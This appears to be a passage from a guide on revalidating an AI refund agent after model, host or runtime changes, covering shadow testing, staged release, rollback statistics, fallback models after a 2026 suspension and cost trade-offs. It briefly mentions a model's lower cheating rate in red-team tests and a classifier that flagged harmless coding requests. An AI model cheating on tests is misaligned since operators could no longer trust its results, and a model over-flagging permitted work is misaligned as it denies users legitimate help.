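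The move to Opus 5.5 needs full revalidation except for the coded limit on single refunds. The model's lower cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests doesn't show whether it follows the shop's refund policy.

The shop should first check the cheaper host's contract and data settings. If the host insists on keeping conversations, the shop can reject it without running any tests. Otherwise, the test suite should include long disputes and cases with many tool calls, where differences between hosts are most likely to appear.

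The shop can start testing the new payment company without a model. It requests refunds of 20,000 and 20,100 cents and checks that only the second requires approval. It then repeats a request after a simulated timeout and compares the payment records with the amounts owed. It doesn't need to test whole refunds with the agent until these checks are done. The courier's tool hasn't changed, but the model now reads a different description of the payment tool, so the shop reruns a few courier cases too. It also needs to check what the new payment company does with customers' data.

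### Side-by-side running and limited release

Before the new version handles live refunds, the shop can run it alongside the old one on shadow traffic (copies of real requests), so that its actions have no live effect. The shop can send read-only calls to a copy of the order database and payments to a test system. It pays for both models during this time. The shop needs a contract with a new host before sending it these requests, because even the copies contain real customers' data.

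Recorded cases work better for runtime updates than for new models. Daily AI in Testing Briefing's *Deterministic Cut-Point Replay Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) describes software that records everything passing between the runtime, the model and the tools. The operator chooses which parts to run live and takes the rest from the recording. To test a runtime update, the shop could replay the old model's outputs, without calling the model, and check that the new runtime still requests approvals and doesn't repeat payments.

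The software also counts the calls at each point. If the new runtime makes a call that isn't in the recording, the test can fail, return an error or let the call through, but the shop should never let a payment through. A successful replay doesn't show how the model would respond if the new runtime gave it a different input, so the shop still needs some complete runs.

The shop could then start the staged release with 1% of refunds, with a supervisor approving every payment. It could expand to 10%, with staff checking a random sample of results, and finally to all new refunds. The version that starts a refund should also finish it. At every stage, the shop should also use invented customers to test for rare violations, because a small release will probably contain few relevant cases.

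### When to roll back

A rollback trigger is a result that requires the operator to return to the old version. The shop should choose its triggers before the release, when nobody is under pressure to keep the new version. One unapproved refund above $200 or one phone number sent to the courier should stop the release immediately.

Triggers based on success rates need more care. Arnob (2026), in *LLM regression testing*, ran the same model ten times on 150 mathematics problems without changing anything. Accuracy ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%, and 22% of the pairs of runs differed by at least 3 points. If the shop compared two such runs in random order and rolled back after any drop of at least 3 points, it would roll back about 11% of the time even though nothing had changed. A paired test on the individual problems found no significant difference between any two runs.

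A rollback decision is much more reliable when it is based on more cases. Suppose the new version really resolves 92% of refunds correctly, and the shop rolls back if the measured rate is 89% or lower. The chance of an unnecessary rollback is 18% after 100 checked refunds and below 0.1% after 1,000. If the true rate had fallen to 86%, checking 1,000 refunds would trigger a rollback more than 99% of the time. With fewer cases, a low rate should lead to more checks instead of an automatic rollback.

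The shop should practise a rollback before it needs one. The old version must still have working credentials, the old tool definitions and access to its model. It must also be able to read any memory the new version has written. A rollback doesn't recover money or withdraw a disclosure, so the shop still has to find the affected customers.

### When there is no time to test

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and the more powerful Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers the same day, but its other models remained available. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms on July 1. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer, according to *Fable's Return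 and Fallout*.

A customer who had validated an agent on Fable 5 therefore could not compare that model with a replacement. If the shop had validated its agent on Fable 5, about 6,300 refunds would have arrived before the model returned. At five minutes per refund, processing them by hand would have taken three or four full-time workers.

The best preparation is a fallback model that has already passed the same tests as the main one. The right fallback depends on what the operator wants to protect against. Another Claude model would have worked in June because the order covered only two Claude models. A model from another developer on another host would also protect against a failure of the whole company. The newest models may be a poor choice, since the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced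 AI models*). An open model on the shop's own servers is harder to withdraw, but the shop would have to maintain it.

A fallback also needs retesting when the workflow changes, and its vendor may retire it. AI in Testing Daily's *Deterministic Controls for AI Testing Infrastructure* (2026) notes that GitHub has retired Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in the business versions of its coding assistant, Copilot. A company that had chosen Opus 4.8 as its Copilot fallback in June would have needed another by mid-November.

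If the main model disappears without warning, the shop could respond in this order:

1. It stops the agent and checks the payment records for every unfinished refund, so that the replacement doesn't pay any of them twice.
2. It changes the payment tool so that every refund needs a person's approval, whatever the amount.
3. It starts the fallback with the tool permissions it had in testing and runs a short set of authority, privacy and payment cases.
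4. It lets the fallback handle simple refunds first and sends disputes to staff.
5. It removes the extra approvals only after checking enough live results.

If the shop has no tested fallback, a new model should do no more than draft decisions, and staff should make the payments and book the courier. Even in an emergency, the shop needs a contract with a new host before using it. If it can't arrange one in time, handling refunds by hand is slower but safer. The strict rule against waivers makes sense here because most customers can wait a day for a refund. A workflow that can't be delayed needs a fallback that doesn't depend on a language model, like the conventional safety procedure in Vyas and colleagues' design.

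Returning to Fable 5 in July was another substitution. The model had the same name, but Anthropic had added a classifier that flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Some flagged requests went to Opus 4.8. Within days, users complained of worse performance, especially on coding and biology questions. A refund agent would probably have triggered the classifier less often than a coding agent, but the shop would still have needed to test both models and switching between them.

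It is hard to predict whether this will happen again. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration hasn't published its framework for advanced AI models, so it is unclear which models the framework covers.

### The cost of testing and the cost of waiting

An operator can avoid some testing by staying on an old model. This is tempting because most replacements in the migration survey took weeks of engineering. Ben Kus of Box also told Marshall that executives often wrongly assume a newer model will give better results.

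Staying on an older model also has drawbacks. Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 at 20% less than the version it replaced, so customers who stayed on the older version gave up that saving. Staying may also mean missing safety improvements, such as Opus 5.5's lower cheating rate. When GitHub retired the older models in Copilot, default settings switched to the replacements automatically, but workflows pinned to a retired model would fail.

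A rough calculation can show whether an optional replacement is worthwhile. If the shop's agent handles 10,000 refunds a month at $0.20 each, it costs $2,000 a month, and a 20% price cut saves $400. Suppose the replacement takes two weeks of an engineer's time at $3,000 a week, plus about $200 for test runs. The shop would need more than 15 months to recover the $6,200, and the vendor might retire the new model before then. A company with ten times as many refunds and the same testing costs would recover the money in less than two months.

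Better results can matter more than a lower price. If the new model also resolved one percentage point more of the refunds correctly, the shop would have 100 fewer mistakes a month. At $20 per mistake, the total benefit would rise to $2,400 a month, and the replacement would pay for itself in under three months. But the shop can't know whether it will get this improvement until it has done at least some of the testing.

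Once a vendor announces a model's retirement date, the shop can no longer avoid revalidation and can choose only when to do it. Waiting until the last week leaves no time for a limited release or a rollback. The shop can save money by skipping optional versions, as long as it tests the next version it adopts while the old model is still running. It should not wait if the current model breaks an authority or privacy limit, because the violations would continue.
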